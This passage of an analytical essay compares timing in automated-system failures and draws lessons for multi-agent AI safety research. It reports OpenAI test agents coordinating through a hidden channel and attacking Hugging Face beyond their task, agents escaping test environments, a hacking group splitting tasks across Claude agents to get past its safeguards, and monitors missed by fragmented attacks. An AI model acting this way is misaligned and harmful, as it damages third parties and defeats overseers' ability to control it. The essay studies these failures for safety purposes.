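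Loopholes explain less of what happened at OpenAI. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly required agents to use only the specified flaw. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those agents still attacked it.

### The five measures for the breach

The deployment-to-harm gap depends on what counts as the system. For the main model there was no gap, because OpenAI never released it. For AI agents in general the gap is more than a year, because companies had been selling them for that long by July 2026. The period that best fits this kind of failure is probably the 60 days from the first message between OpenAI's agents to the first theft from Hugging Face. Much of the activity in that period took place inside OpenAI, but on 26 May agents put a small program on Hugging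 Face's own site using login details that other people had exposed, and on 9 July agents ran code on a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up there.

The break-in lasted about 44 hours, from when data first left Hugging Face to the last large theft. The episode lasted a little over four days if measured from the first message on the rebuilt service.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its agents might be involved. If the episode began with the first message in May, the delay was 69 days. Staff who could have stopped the run knew about the message board by 27 June, 46 days after that first message, but they did not recognise what it could lead to, so 69 days fits the definition better than 46. AISI's delay was at most about three days.

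Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, a week before OpenAI linked it to its test agents. OpenAI's response delay can only be measured for the later attack on its own systems, where staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. AISI ended all its runs within an hour.

Some remedies could be applied almost immediately. OpenAI could block the test and the shared service within a day, and AISI already used tighter internet controls in all its other tests. Wider monitoring took longer, even though OpenAI was building on an existing programme. When it published its report on 26 August, five weeks after making the link, it was still extending the monitoring to all work in which models use tools. OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist messages from unverified sources, but has not said how long this will take.

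## What the cases share, and how representative they are

The six groups of cases differ widely in timing. In the table, M marks a figure from dated records, E an estimate and U an unknown. A dash means the measure does not apply, because researchers staged the events and were already watching.

| Case | Deployment-to-harm gap | Event speed | Detection delay | Response delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
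| Crash of May 2010 | 3 years, or 13 from the E-mini's launch (E) | 13½ minutes (M) | Almost none in futures; hours for regulators (M) | Almost none in futures; nobody stopped the fall in shares (M) | 5 weeks to 10 years (M) |
| German petrol prices | About 1 year (E) | 8–10 months (E) | At least 2 years (E) | U | U |
| American rents | 4–9 years (E) | At least 10 years (E) | 9–13 years (E) | 15 months from the lawsuit, 37 from the first article (M) | U |
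| AWS outage | U, probably several years | Immediate (M) | 50 minutes (M) | 1 h 47 min for the database, 13 h 42 min in all (M) | 8 days for the fault itself (M) |
| AI agents in shared spaces | No serious harm on Moltbook after 8 months (M) | 6 minutes to 9 days (M) | – | – | U |
| Hugging Face breach | 60 days (M) | 44 hours (M) | 9 days, or 69 from the first message (M) | 5½ hours, in a later attack (M) | 1 day for a block; over 5 weeks for monitoring (M) |

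The figures for how fast each event unfolded are the most reliable, because exchanges and servers log every second of an episode. Those for the time between deployment and harm are the weakest, since nobody records when a kind of software came into real use. Even the 60 days given for the Hugging Face breach depend on which starting date is used.

### Too fast to stop, or too gradual to notice

The harm took an instant in the AWS outage and at least ten years in the rental market. The AWS record emptied at once, probably after years of normal operation, whereas petrol margins rose over many months, starting only about a year after stations adopted the software. Five harmful cases are too few to establish a correlation, but they show that how fast the harm happens is a poor guide to how long the system had been running before the harm began.

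People noticed the fastest events almost immediately but could do very little while they were happening. Rents and petrol margins rose slowly enough to leave plenty of time to act, but for years nobody with the power to act noticed.

The Hugging Face breach was fast and hard to recognise, because OpenAI, the only company that could stop the agents at the source, did not know they were its own.

Once someone had recognised the problem, the speed of the response depended mostly on who controlled the systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts groups of AI agents by who controls them into those governed by one organisation, those run by several organisations that follow shared rules, and those with no authority covering all the agents.

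The older cases fit that scheme fairly well, although Reid and colleagues designed it for language-model agents. AWS owned every process involved and could freeze them within hours. The futures traders of 2010 belonged to many firms but traded under one exchange's rules, so a single automatic halt stopped them all. Share trading had no common halt, and the exchanges needed five weeks to agree on one. German petrol stations shared no rules except the law, which did not clearly forbid what their software was doing.

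### Repairs and safeguards

The systems usually recovered, but most of the people who lost money did not get it back. Share prices soon recovered in May 2010, but people whose sales the exchanges did not cancel still lost money. AWS customers bore the cost of the hours lost before it restored its database. Hugging Face could replace stolen logins but not take back the code that agents had copied.

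Renters will receive some money, while German drivers have received nothing. Spread over the months they cover, the renters' settlements come to about 4%, before legal fees, of the monthly overpayment that the best available study estimates for 2019.

An automatic safeguard stopped the harm in only one case, when the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. That safeguard measured a clearly defined quantity and could pause trading for everyone in that market. The AWS outage involved several safeguards, and some of them made it worse. OpenAI had switched off some of its protections for the test. Nobody had installed a safeguard against slowly rising rents or petrol prices, and it is hard to say what one would have measured.

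### What the incident registers contain

Incident registers, public catalogues of reported failures, ought to show whether these six groups are typical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest one devoted to AI agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) harmed a real person or organisation.

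Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% describes their collection and not the risk of using an agent. The reason is clear when one splits the full register by how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
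| Researchers demonstrated a failure | 86 | 3 |

Of all 487 records, 38% involve real harm. If people had published half as many vulnerability reports and demonstrations, that share would be about 53%, even though agents would have done the same damage. The 24% figure is just as sensitive, rising to 40% without the records from the ten websites that supplied the most. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the register's website, also warns that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

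The number of records in which agents affected each other is unknown, because none of the register's categories matches an interaction failure. One category covers multi-agent systems, but an agent in such a system can fail by itself. Another covers messages between agents that someone has forged or altered, which is an attack. A third, for cascading failures, includes faults that spread between sessions of a single agent.

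The published figures suggest a rough ceiling of 38 interaction failures among the 336 records. That is how many records describe failures without an attacker, 34 of them with real harm, and an interaction failure should be among them if it has no attacker. The true number is probably much lower, because Kumar and colleagues describe failures without an attacker as things like destructive commands and unrequested publication, which need only one agent. The ceiling isn't strict, since a curator could reasonably file something like the Hugging Face breach under attacks.

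The register also leaves out most of the cases described here. It covers only generative systems and physical ones such as self-driving cars, not trading programs, pricing software or the AWS processes.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 695 incidents. They come from two general catalogues, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The paper examines how agents fail the people who use or encounter them, and sorts the incidents into 12 types, such as an agent exceeding its task or ignoring an attempt to stop it.

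This study cannot supply a count either, because it excludes failures that happen entirely among agents unless the consequences reach people. None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, although such conflicts are a large part of what multi-agent safety researchers worry about. These conflicts may be rare, or journalists may have no way to see them.

A comparison between the two catalogues gives some idea of how much they miss. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. AIAAIC therefore contained 6 of the other catalogue's 16, or 37.5%. If it contained the same share of all publicised incidents of this kind, the total would be

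20 / 0.375 ≈ 53,

and about 23 of them would be in neither catalogue. The numbers are small, so this is only a rough guide. Different titles for the same incident would make the estimate too high, while the catalogues' shared reliance on press reports would make it too low. And it says nothing about incidents that never became public.

### The evidence in February 2026 and since

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), the main international review of AI risks, names poor coordination, conflict and collusion as ways in which groups of agents can fail. It judges that "empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited", and adds that the risks may grow as such systems become more common. It also says it is unclear whether research on older kinds of software agent applies to agents built on language models. That doubt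 affects the four of the six groups in the table that involve no language models.

The strongest new evidence since February is the Hugging Face breach. It was the subject of the first brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February report, also co-chairs the panel. Its press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes him as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

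That is true of Hugging Face, since the agents entered its live site, but less true of the agents, which OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off. The panel was also mainly concerned with people losing control of agents, and less with how the agents influenced one another.

Anderson counts three of the most prominent recent incidents as ones where the use of multiple agents was important. They are the Hugging Face breach, the British tests later that month, and a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In the spying campaign, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 got around Claude's safeguards by splitting its work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate Claude agents. But people directed that campaign, and in the British tests coordination between agents made little difference to the worst behaviour. Only the Hugging Face breach is good evidence of an interaction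 failure, and it is a partial one.

Advice to companies now goes beyond the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the stability of groups of agents as a separate principle and recommends testing agents together even when each has passed its own safety tests. This advice reflects what experts expect and does not measure how often failures between agents occur.

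So the February judgement still seems right for AI agents in ordinary commercial use. One reason may be that few of them interact. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and found that companies run many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. When a customer-facing system uses several agents, one usually passes the whole query to another, and often only one is active at a time. Coding tools that start several worker agents at once are an exception. The small number of known failures could therefore mean that interacting agents are fairly safe, or only that they have had few chances to fail.

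### Which way the known cases mislead

People would most like to use past cases to estimate the time between deployment and harm in new ones, but reporting distorts that figure more than any other.

People report dramatic failures more readily than quiet ones, which makes the gap before harm appears look too long. Dating the harm to renters from the first major press investigation would have put the gap at 17 years, but later estimates found signs of harm after about four. The effect on petrol margins came to light only because Germany publishes every station's prices, and similar harm could have begun just as early in countries that do not. Wang and colleagues note that their own set rarely includes failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody noticed.

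Attention to dramatic cases can occasionally have the opposite effect. Alarming posts from Moltbook spread within days of its launch, and someone counting carelessly might have recorded a gap of less than a week, although the activity turned out to be mostly human.

Uneventful interactions never enter a register, and leaving them out makes the gap look too short. Suppose ten kinds of interacting system come into use. Three do serious harm, after one, three and four years, and the other seven run for ten years without any. Someone who knows only about the failures will calculate an average gap of 2.7 years. If every system has the same constant risk, a better estimate divides the total years of use by the number of failures:

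(1 + 3 + 4 + 7 × 10) / 3 = 26 years.

The size of this error depends on how long the harmless systems have been running. If those seven had each been in use for only eight months, like Moltbook, the estimate would be 4.2 years, because a short period without a failure is weak evidence about the risk. Most groups of AI agents are still that new. Companies also haven't been selling agents long enough for anyone to observe a ten-year gap, so any gap observed so far has to be short.

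No register can currently correct for this. Kumar and colleagues point out that they don't know how many agents are in use, and that people rarely report it when safeguards work.

Companies also choose what to disclose. If they keep early failures private, the first known harm comes later than the first actual harm, and the gap again looks longer than it was. OpenAI staff had seen their agents' message board by about 26 May, but outsiders did not learn that the agents had coordinated through a hidden channel until a conference talk on 5 August. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported newly released details two weeks later. If the agents had not broken into another company, the public might never have heard about the board.

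Until that talk, someone filling in a register would have had little reason to record the breach as an interaction failure. Identifying an interaction failure usually takes private records from every agent involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes existing reporting processes as relying largely on public data, which leaves out agents' written reasoning and browsing history. For 390 of the 487 records in the agent register, public sources do not establish even the simpler matter of whether a safeguard worked.

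Secrecy can also make the gap look too short. AWS has not said when it began using the programs behind its outage, and outsiders who counted from a later, better-known date would underestimate the gap. But companies usually advertise launches and have good reason to keep quiet about failures, so on balance secrecy probably makes the gap look too long.

A proposed reporting scheme called SAFE might reduce this problem. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's draft guidelines would require companies to report incidents regardless of intent, and even if someone believed the environment was only simulated. The scheme is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which has existed for decades. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA itself says that system's reports cannot show how often incidents occur. A scheme for agents would reveal more failures,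 but it would not count the interactions that went well.

These biases do not simply cancel out. Among systems known to have failed, the first serious harm probably came earlier than the table suggests. A new kind of system picked at random would probably run longer than those in the table before doing serious harm, and might never do any.

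## Whether the cases show that the work cannot wait

Reporting distorts the dates in these cases, but we can still use the cases to test whether safety work on interacting systems has to start early. The answer depends on the time between deployment and harm, G, and the lead time of a safeguard, L.

If work on a safeguard starts at deployment and takes a time L, the safeguard arrives before the first harm when L is shorter than G. When L is longer, people go unprotected for L − G after that harm. If the work starts only at the first harm, they go unprotected for all of L, and for longer if nobody recognises the harm straight away.

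The crash of May 2010 and the Hugging Face breach both have dated remedies:

| Case | Safeguard | Lead time | Time unprotected if work starts at deployment | Time unprotected if work starts at the first harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash, G = 3 years | Halts for single shares | 5 weeks | None | 5 weeks |
| 2010 crash, G = 3 years | Price bands | 2 years 11 months | None | 2 years 11 months |
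| 2010 crash, G = 3 years | Consolidated audit trail | 10 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Hugging Face, G = 60 days | Block on the shared service | 1 day | None | 1 day |
| Hugging Face, G = 60 days | Wider monitoring | 90 days (invented) | 30 days | 90 days |

OpenAI was still extending its monitoring after five weeks, so the true lead time is unknown. The company also took nine days to recognise that its agents were responsible, which adds nine days to the last column for that case.

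Starting the work at deployment never saves more than G. If deployment is dated to 2007, the audit trail would still have come seven years after the crash, and only work that began before 2007 could have shortened that delay further. But if deployment is dated to the E-mini's launch, G is 13 years, and even the audit trail would have been ready three years before the crash. The crash can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which date is used for deployment.

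The lead times in the table may also underestimate how long the work takes when it starts early, because the exchanges agreed on their remedies under pressure from a crash that everyone had seen. Suppose that without the crash they would have needed six years to agree on price bands. If they had started in 2007, the bands would have arrived in 2013, the year they actually did. An early start helps only if the lack of pressure adds less than G to the time the work takes.

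### The argument from speed

The formula has no term for how fast an event happens. If the crash had taken 13 hours instead of 13 minutes, G would have been the same, and L probably would have been too.

Speed affects how much damage people suffer while they are unprotected. Roughly,

expected loss = time without protection × events per year × loss per event.

A fast event can cause a larger loss because nobody has time to stop it. That is a reason to care more about any given period without protection, but it isn't evidence of how long the period will last.

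The argument from speed is right that events too fast for people to handle need an automatic safeguard, and that safeguard has to be finished before the event. When a harm is slow, people can do some of the work while it develops. German petrol margins took eight to ten months to peak, so a remedy that took six months could have prevented part of the rise if someone had started on it when margins first moved. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a safeguard that someone began building at 2:32 p.m. could not have helped that afternoon.

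The Hugging Face breach falls between these two. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports Hugging Face's own count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. Nobody could have reviewed each action in time, but a person who understood an alert and had clear authority to act on it could have stopped the whole run within hours.

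Installing a safeguard in advance also means guessing what the event will look like. The Chicago exchange guessed well when it limited how far a chain of orders could move the E-mini, whereas the fall never reached the threshold for the market-wide circuit breaker. Research can improve such guesses, but to decide when it must start, people still have to estimate when the first harm will come and subtract the lead time.

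### When people ignore the warnings they have

Critics of early work can point out that several of these failures came after a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. People who do not act on an alert about their own system seem unlikely to act on a research paper.

This is a good objection to research that ends with a published warning, but it is weaker against research that helps people interpret an alert. Staff had treated the trouble mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and listed four behaviours behind it: cheating to get a good score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other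 agents. The last two concern how agents affect each other. Staff who already knew those signs might have recognised the message board as a reason to stop.

They might also have let the run continue, since stopping a test causes delay and costs money, and some alerts are false. Research can help by showing which signs usually come before serious trouble, but a company still has to decide in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence.

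### Predictions that nobody used

Anderson writes of the recent incidents that "None of this was unanticipated." He cites the 2025 survey in which Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. He also cites *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned of rogue groups of agents, agents that work together to manipulate people, and attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

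These warnings show that researchers can identify some real dangers before they occur, which counters the claim that early work is bound to miss them. They are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because a survey that lists many dangers will probably include some that later happen. A fair assessment would also count the dangers that have not happened. Anderson works for the foundation that published the survey, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

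The dates suggest that this case is less helpful to supporters of early research. The survey appeared in February 2025, about 17 months before the breach, and OpenAI later needed one day to block the shared service. OpenAI therefore had time to install at least that safeguard after the warning. The prediction did little because nobody used it to change how OpenAI ran its tests.

However, the warnings Anderson cites were also too general to show OpenAI what to change. OpenAI says it meant most of its agents to stay isolated, while a fraction of its training let agents delegate work to others and talk to them. A useful warning would have been that agents trained to cooperate might look for partners in tests where they should work alone, and that they could do so through any service they could all write to. Identifying that specific danger from the general one takes further research, preferably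 with access to the company's systems.

Testing is one way to take that step, and companies have done little of it. Anderson finds that, apart from some basic tests in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, the reports companies publish with new models include only one test of several agents together. That test was a simulated business competition in which Claude models formed cartels. Companies can't respond to a tendency they haven't measured, so testing is a practical place for early work to start.

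His own predictions also show how hard it is to be specific. He expects groups of rogue agents to develop more ambitious goals than their individual members have, partly because agents with ambitious goals need more help. He concedes that the breach is mixed evidence for this, since the agents kept to the modest goal of getting through their test.

### Whether it was enough to learn from failure

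Most of the systems in these cases recovered, and their owners usually fixed the fault. One could say that society learned from its mistakes and that the harm was acceptable.

Delay often cost more than this suggests. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about rents, and if a remedy would have worked fully, each year of delay cost American renters about $1.25 billion at 2019 levels. Research that brought the remedy forward by even a few months would have saved renters far more than it cost. Even recoverable harm can therefore justify early work, but one has to show this by comparing costs, not just declare the matter urgent.

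A record of recoverable failures also does not show that future ones will be recoverable. People can only study failures they survived, so the record would contain no extinction-level failure even if one were possible. The past is more informative about lesser harms. But the systems in these cases had limited reach, and nobody knows how much worse a failure could be among agents that can write software and act across many companies.

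Learning from an incident also takes time. The Decoder reports that METR, whose staff helped investigate the breach, wants independent researchers to study serious incidents and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models again, read complete records and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. This comes before anyone starts on the remedy, so it adds to the time without protection.

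There had also been many smaller failures to learn from. In May 2026, two months before the breach, METR published 44 incidents in which agents from the major companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. OpenAI was one of the companies that contributed to the report. The incidents were a warning that agents could escape, though not necessarily that they could recruit each other, and two months may have been too short to act on that warning.

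### How much old programs reveal about new agents

AI agents are far more flexible than trading programs, and some researchers doubt that the 2010 crash is a useful precedent. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an essay on AI with human-level general ability, quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who used the crash as an analogy for what could happen as AI systems interact more widely. The essay concludes that researchers have offered little compelling explanation of why many AIs, each aligned with its user, would together cause a catastrophe. One reader thought Critch should have used the times when states came close to nuclear war as his analogy instead. Another doubted that researchers had studied conflicts among learning agents enough to know whether such conflicts produce any important new kind of failure.

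The doubts are reasonable if the aim is to predict catastrophe or to take a value of G from these cases. Thirteen years of electronic futures trading are almost no guide to how soon AI agents will do harm. Some lead times apply better to AI agents, because they depended on people. For example, a shared record of what agents do at thousands of companies would face much the same obstacles as the audit trail.

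Early researchers may also study the wrong systems, which is the main reason Ord discounts their work so heavily. Some recent evidence supports this concern. Anderson notes that many older accounts of dangerous AI describe an agent with one hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. The agents at OpenAI seem instead to have had a goal that depended on their situation, that of doing well in the test. Anderson also cites a 2026 experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, in which harmful ideas spread between agents but were easy to contain. He suspects that such experiments may not reproduce the ideas that spread in real groups.

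Other early work outlasted the systems it studied. Researchers could reuse the simulated market of Calvano and his co-authors with language models, but by early 2025 the methods for teaching simple agents to cooperate had not transferred to those models. Test environments and measures may therefore be a safer early investment than solutions fitted to one kind of agent.

### The best case for waiting

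The strongest argument for waiting is that AI will do much of the research. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on how to prioritise research on AI strategy, recommends a "just-in-time" approach because people have more questions than they can answer, and AI will at some point greatly increase their capacity. Work done today on a problem that matters only after that point could be worth a tiny fraction of what it seems to be worth. The essay defines that point as when capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level, and its rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

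On this view, someone who spends 2026 on the theory of how superintelligent agents should divide resources is neglecting problems that only people in 2026 can solve. The essay would have researchers postpone late-stage problems by default, unless they have a particular reason to address one now.

The argument seems to fit bargaining between advanced AIs especially well. A reader commenting on DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argued that most of these problems are technical and that AIs should be good at solving them. Future AIs would have strong motives to avoid damaging conflict and would know the circumstances directly. Work done now might not help them.

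DiGiovanni agrees that some problems can wait, but fewer than the reader thinks. One reason is that an AI could face a serious bargaining problem before it is good at bargaining. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units, and each must commit to a demand before seeing the other's. Each believes there is a 70% chance that the other will accept whatever is left and a 30% chance that it will insist on half. Demanding 50 would then bring 50 for certain. Demanding 80 would bring, on average,

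0.7 × 80 = 56.

Both demand 80 and get nothing because each has misjudged the other, not because either made a mistake in arithmetic. Greater skill at other tasks would not necessarily correct that misjudgment. DiGiovanni adds that developers may build poor bargaining rules into early AIs, and that ways of making a promise believable may take time to establish.

The just-in-time argument also depends on how likely the help is to arrive in time. A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* calculates that if later AI work has a 50% chance of making today's work on a topic redundant, today's work loses about half its value, and at 90% it loses nine-tenths. Suppose also that the value of further work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done. Then for every 100 researchers on a topic that cannot be postponed, the best division of effort puts 50 on an equally important topic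 with a 50% chance of redundancy, or 10 on one with a 90% chance.

One of the essay's authors accepted the arithmetic but thought that chances above 90% are sometimes justified. The author suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The reader replied that outside researchers might lack access to the best tools, people might need the answer earlier than expected, or AI might become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. Nobody can settle this with data yet, but the calculation shows that even strong confidence in future AI is a reason to do less work now and rarely a reason to do none.

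AI help would also shorten some parts of the lead time much more than others. If AI had reduced the two years of rule-making for the audit trail to a week, the remedy would still have taken about eight years. Another reader of the essay argues that strategy is almost purely thinking, while other preparation, such as building physical defences or a coalition, has delays that thinking cannot remove. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* suggests asking how well a problem divides into parts that many workers can do at the same time. A million AI researchers would help less with a problem that needs one long series of steps.

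Not everyone who wants to rely on AIs to do research concludes that safety work can wait. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes handing almost all management of AI risk to AIs as one of the main strategies, and most of the preparation for that has to happen before the handover. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends trying extremely hard to make this automation work, because people may need to do a great deal of safety research very quickly. But Carlsmith sees many ways it could fail and thinks restraint in building more capable AI remains extremely important.

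*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* takes the more pessimistic view that starting early is not enough. It concerns the problems that would remain after people had learned to align single AIs, including conflict between AIs. The essay argues that if AI transforms the world within a decade, ordinary research will probably fail to solve most of these problems. It adds that AI is unlikely to help in time, because AI will probably become better at AI research than at philosophy. It favors pausing the most advanced development, but says a pause is probably not achievable.

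In the formula, a pause delays the first harm instead of shortening L. That could help even when nobody knows how to speed up the research. But the pessimism is much less convincing for a message limit or an alarm than for unsolved questions in ethics. One reader thought many of the problems the essay raises were solvable and mainly needed better governance.

### What this means for the three kinds of deferral

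Waiting for wide deployment works only if people notice that it has begun. Companies have sold AI agents for more than a year, so it has already begun for single agents. It may not have begun for interacting agents, since Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect them on purpose. Nobody counts these connections, so work planned to start when they become common could easily start late, even if the gap turned out to be long.

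Anyone who planned to wait for a real failure before working on unsanctioned coordination now has one in the Hugging Face breach. There has not yet been such a case involving prices set by language models or agents whose owners have conflicting interests. But the petrol station case suggests that a first failure in those areas may continue for years before anyone with the power to act recognises it.

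Waiting for AI researchers is much more reasonable for agents that nobody can yet build than for agents already in use, whose interactions have already begun to cause harm. By the essay's guess of five years, the help will arrive in about 2031, or in early 2028 at the optimistic end of its range. The essay does not recommend waiting where harm has already begun, and its list of early priorities includes how to get the benefits of better coordination without helping bad actors collude.

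### Which work can wait

The case for starting early is clearest for monitoring and automatic halts. Simple versions, such as a cap on messages or a ceiling on a price, need little new research and have short lead times. Under the formula, a company could therefore delay them until deployment, but not until the first harm. Since nobody knows when that will come, the sensible time to install them is before the agents start work.

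Better monitors will take longer to develop. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor can miss an attack if it checks each agent separately, because each part of the work looks harmless on its own. He recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from another model family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. He also warns that punishing agents whenever a monitor catches them could teach them to hide their behaviour. Researchers can study these problems with current agents, which greatly reduces the risk of working on the wrong system.

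Most theory of cooperation can wait longer because it consists largely of thinking, which future AI should speed up more than rule-making or installation. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises putting a little effort even into questions one plans to postpone, in case the expected help from AI does not come. That seems right for detailed theories of how superintelligent agents should make deals.

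Two parts of the theory should not wait. Developers need to know which bargaining rules are dangerous before they train agents to negotiate for people. They also need to know whether AI workers and AI checkers will stay independent of each other before they hand safety research over to AI. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. If that holds in practice, testing each AI researcher separately would not show that the whole team is safe to rely on.

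Legal work divides in a similar way. *Which questions can't we punt?* would postpone designing legal systems for living with superintelligent agents, because that world may not resemble the one lawyers imagine today. It makes an exception for rules that help people manage weaker AI or prepare for later rules. Detailed restrictions can also restrict the wrong thing when nobody yet knows the mechanism behind a failure, as may have happened with the limits on private data in the RealPage settlement.

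Rules about records and access, however, are useful whichever mechanism turns out to matter. Investigators need to know which agents were running, who owned them and what they wrote to each other. METR's proposal for independent investigations would also require companies to let outsiders run the models involved and interview staff. Lawmakers can settle those terms before an incident, when a company cannot yet know what the records will reveal. If the American audit trail is any guide, getting every company to follow the rules will take far longer than agreeing on them.
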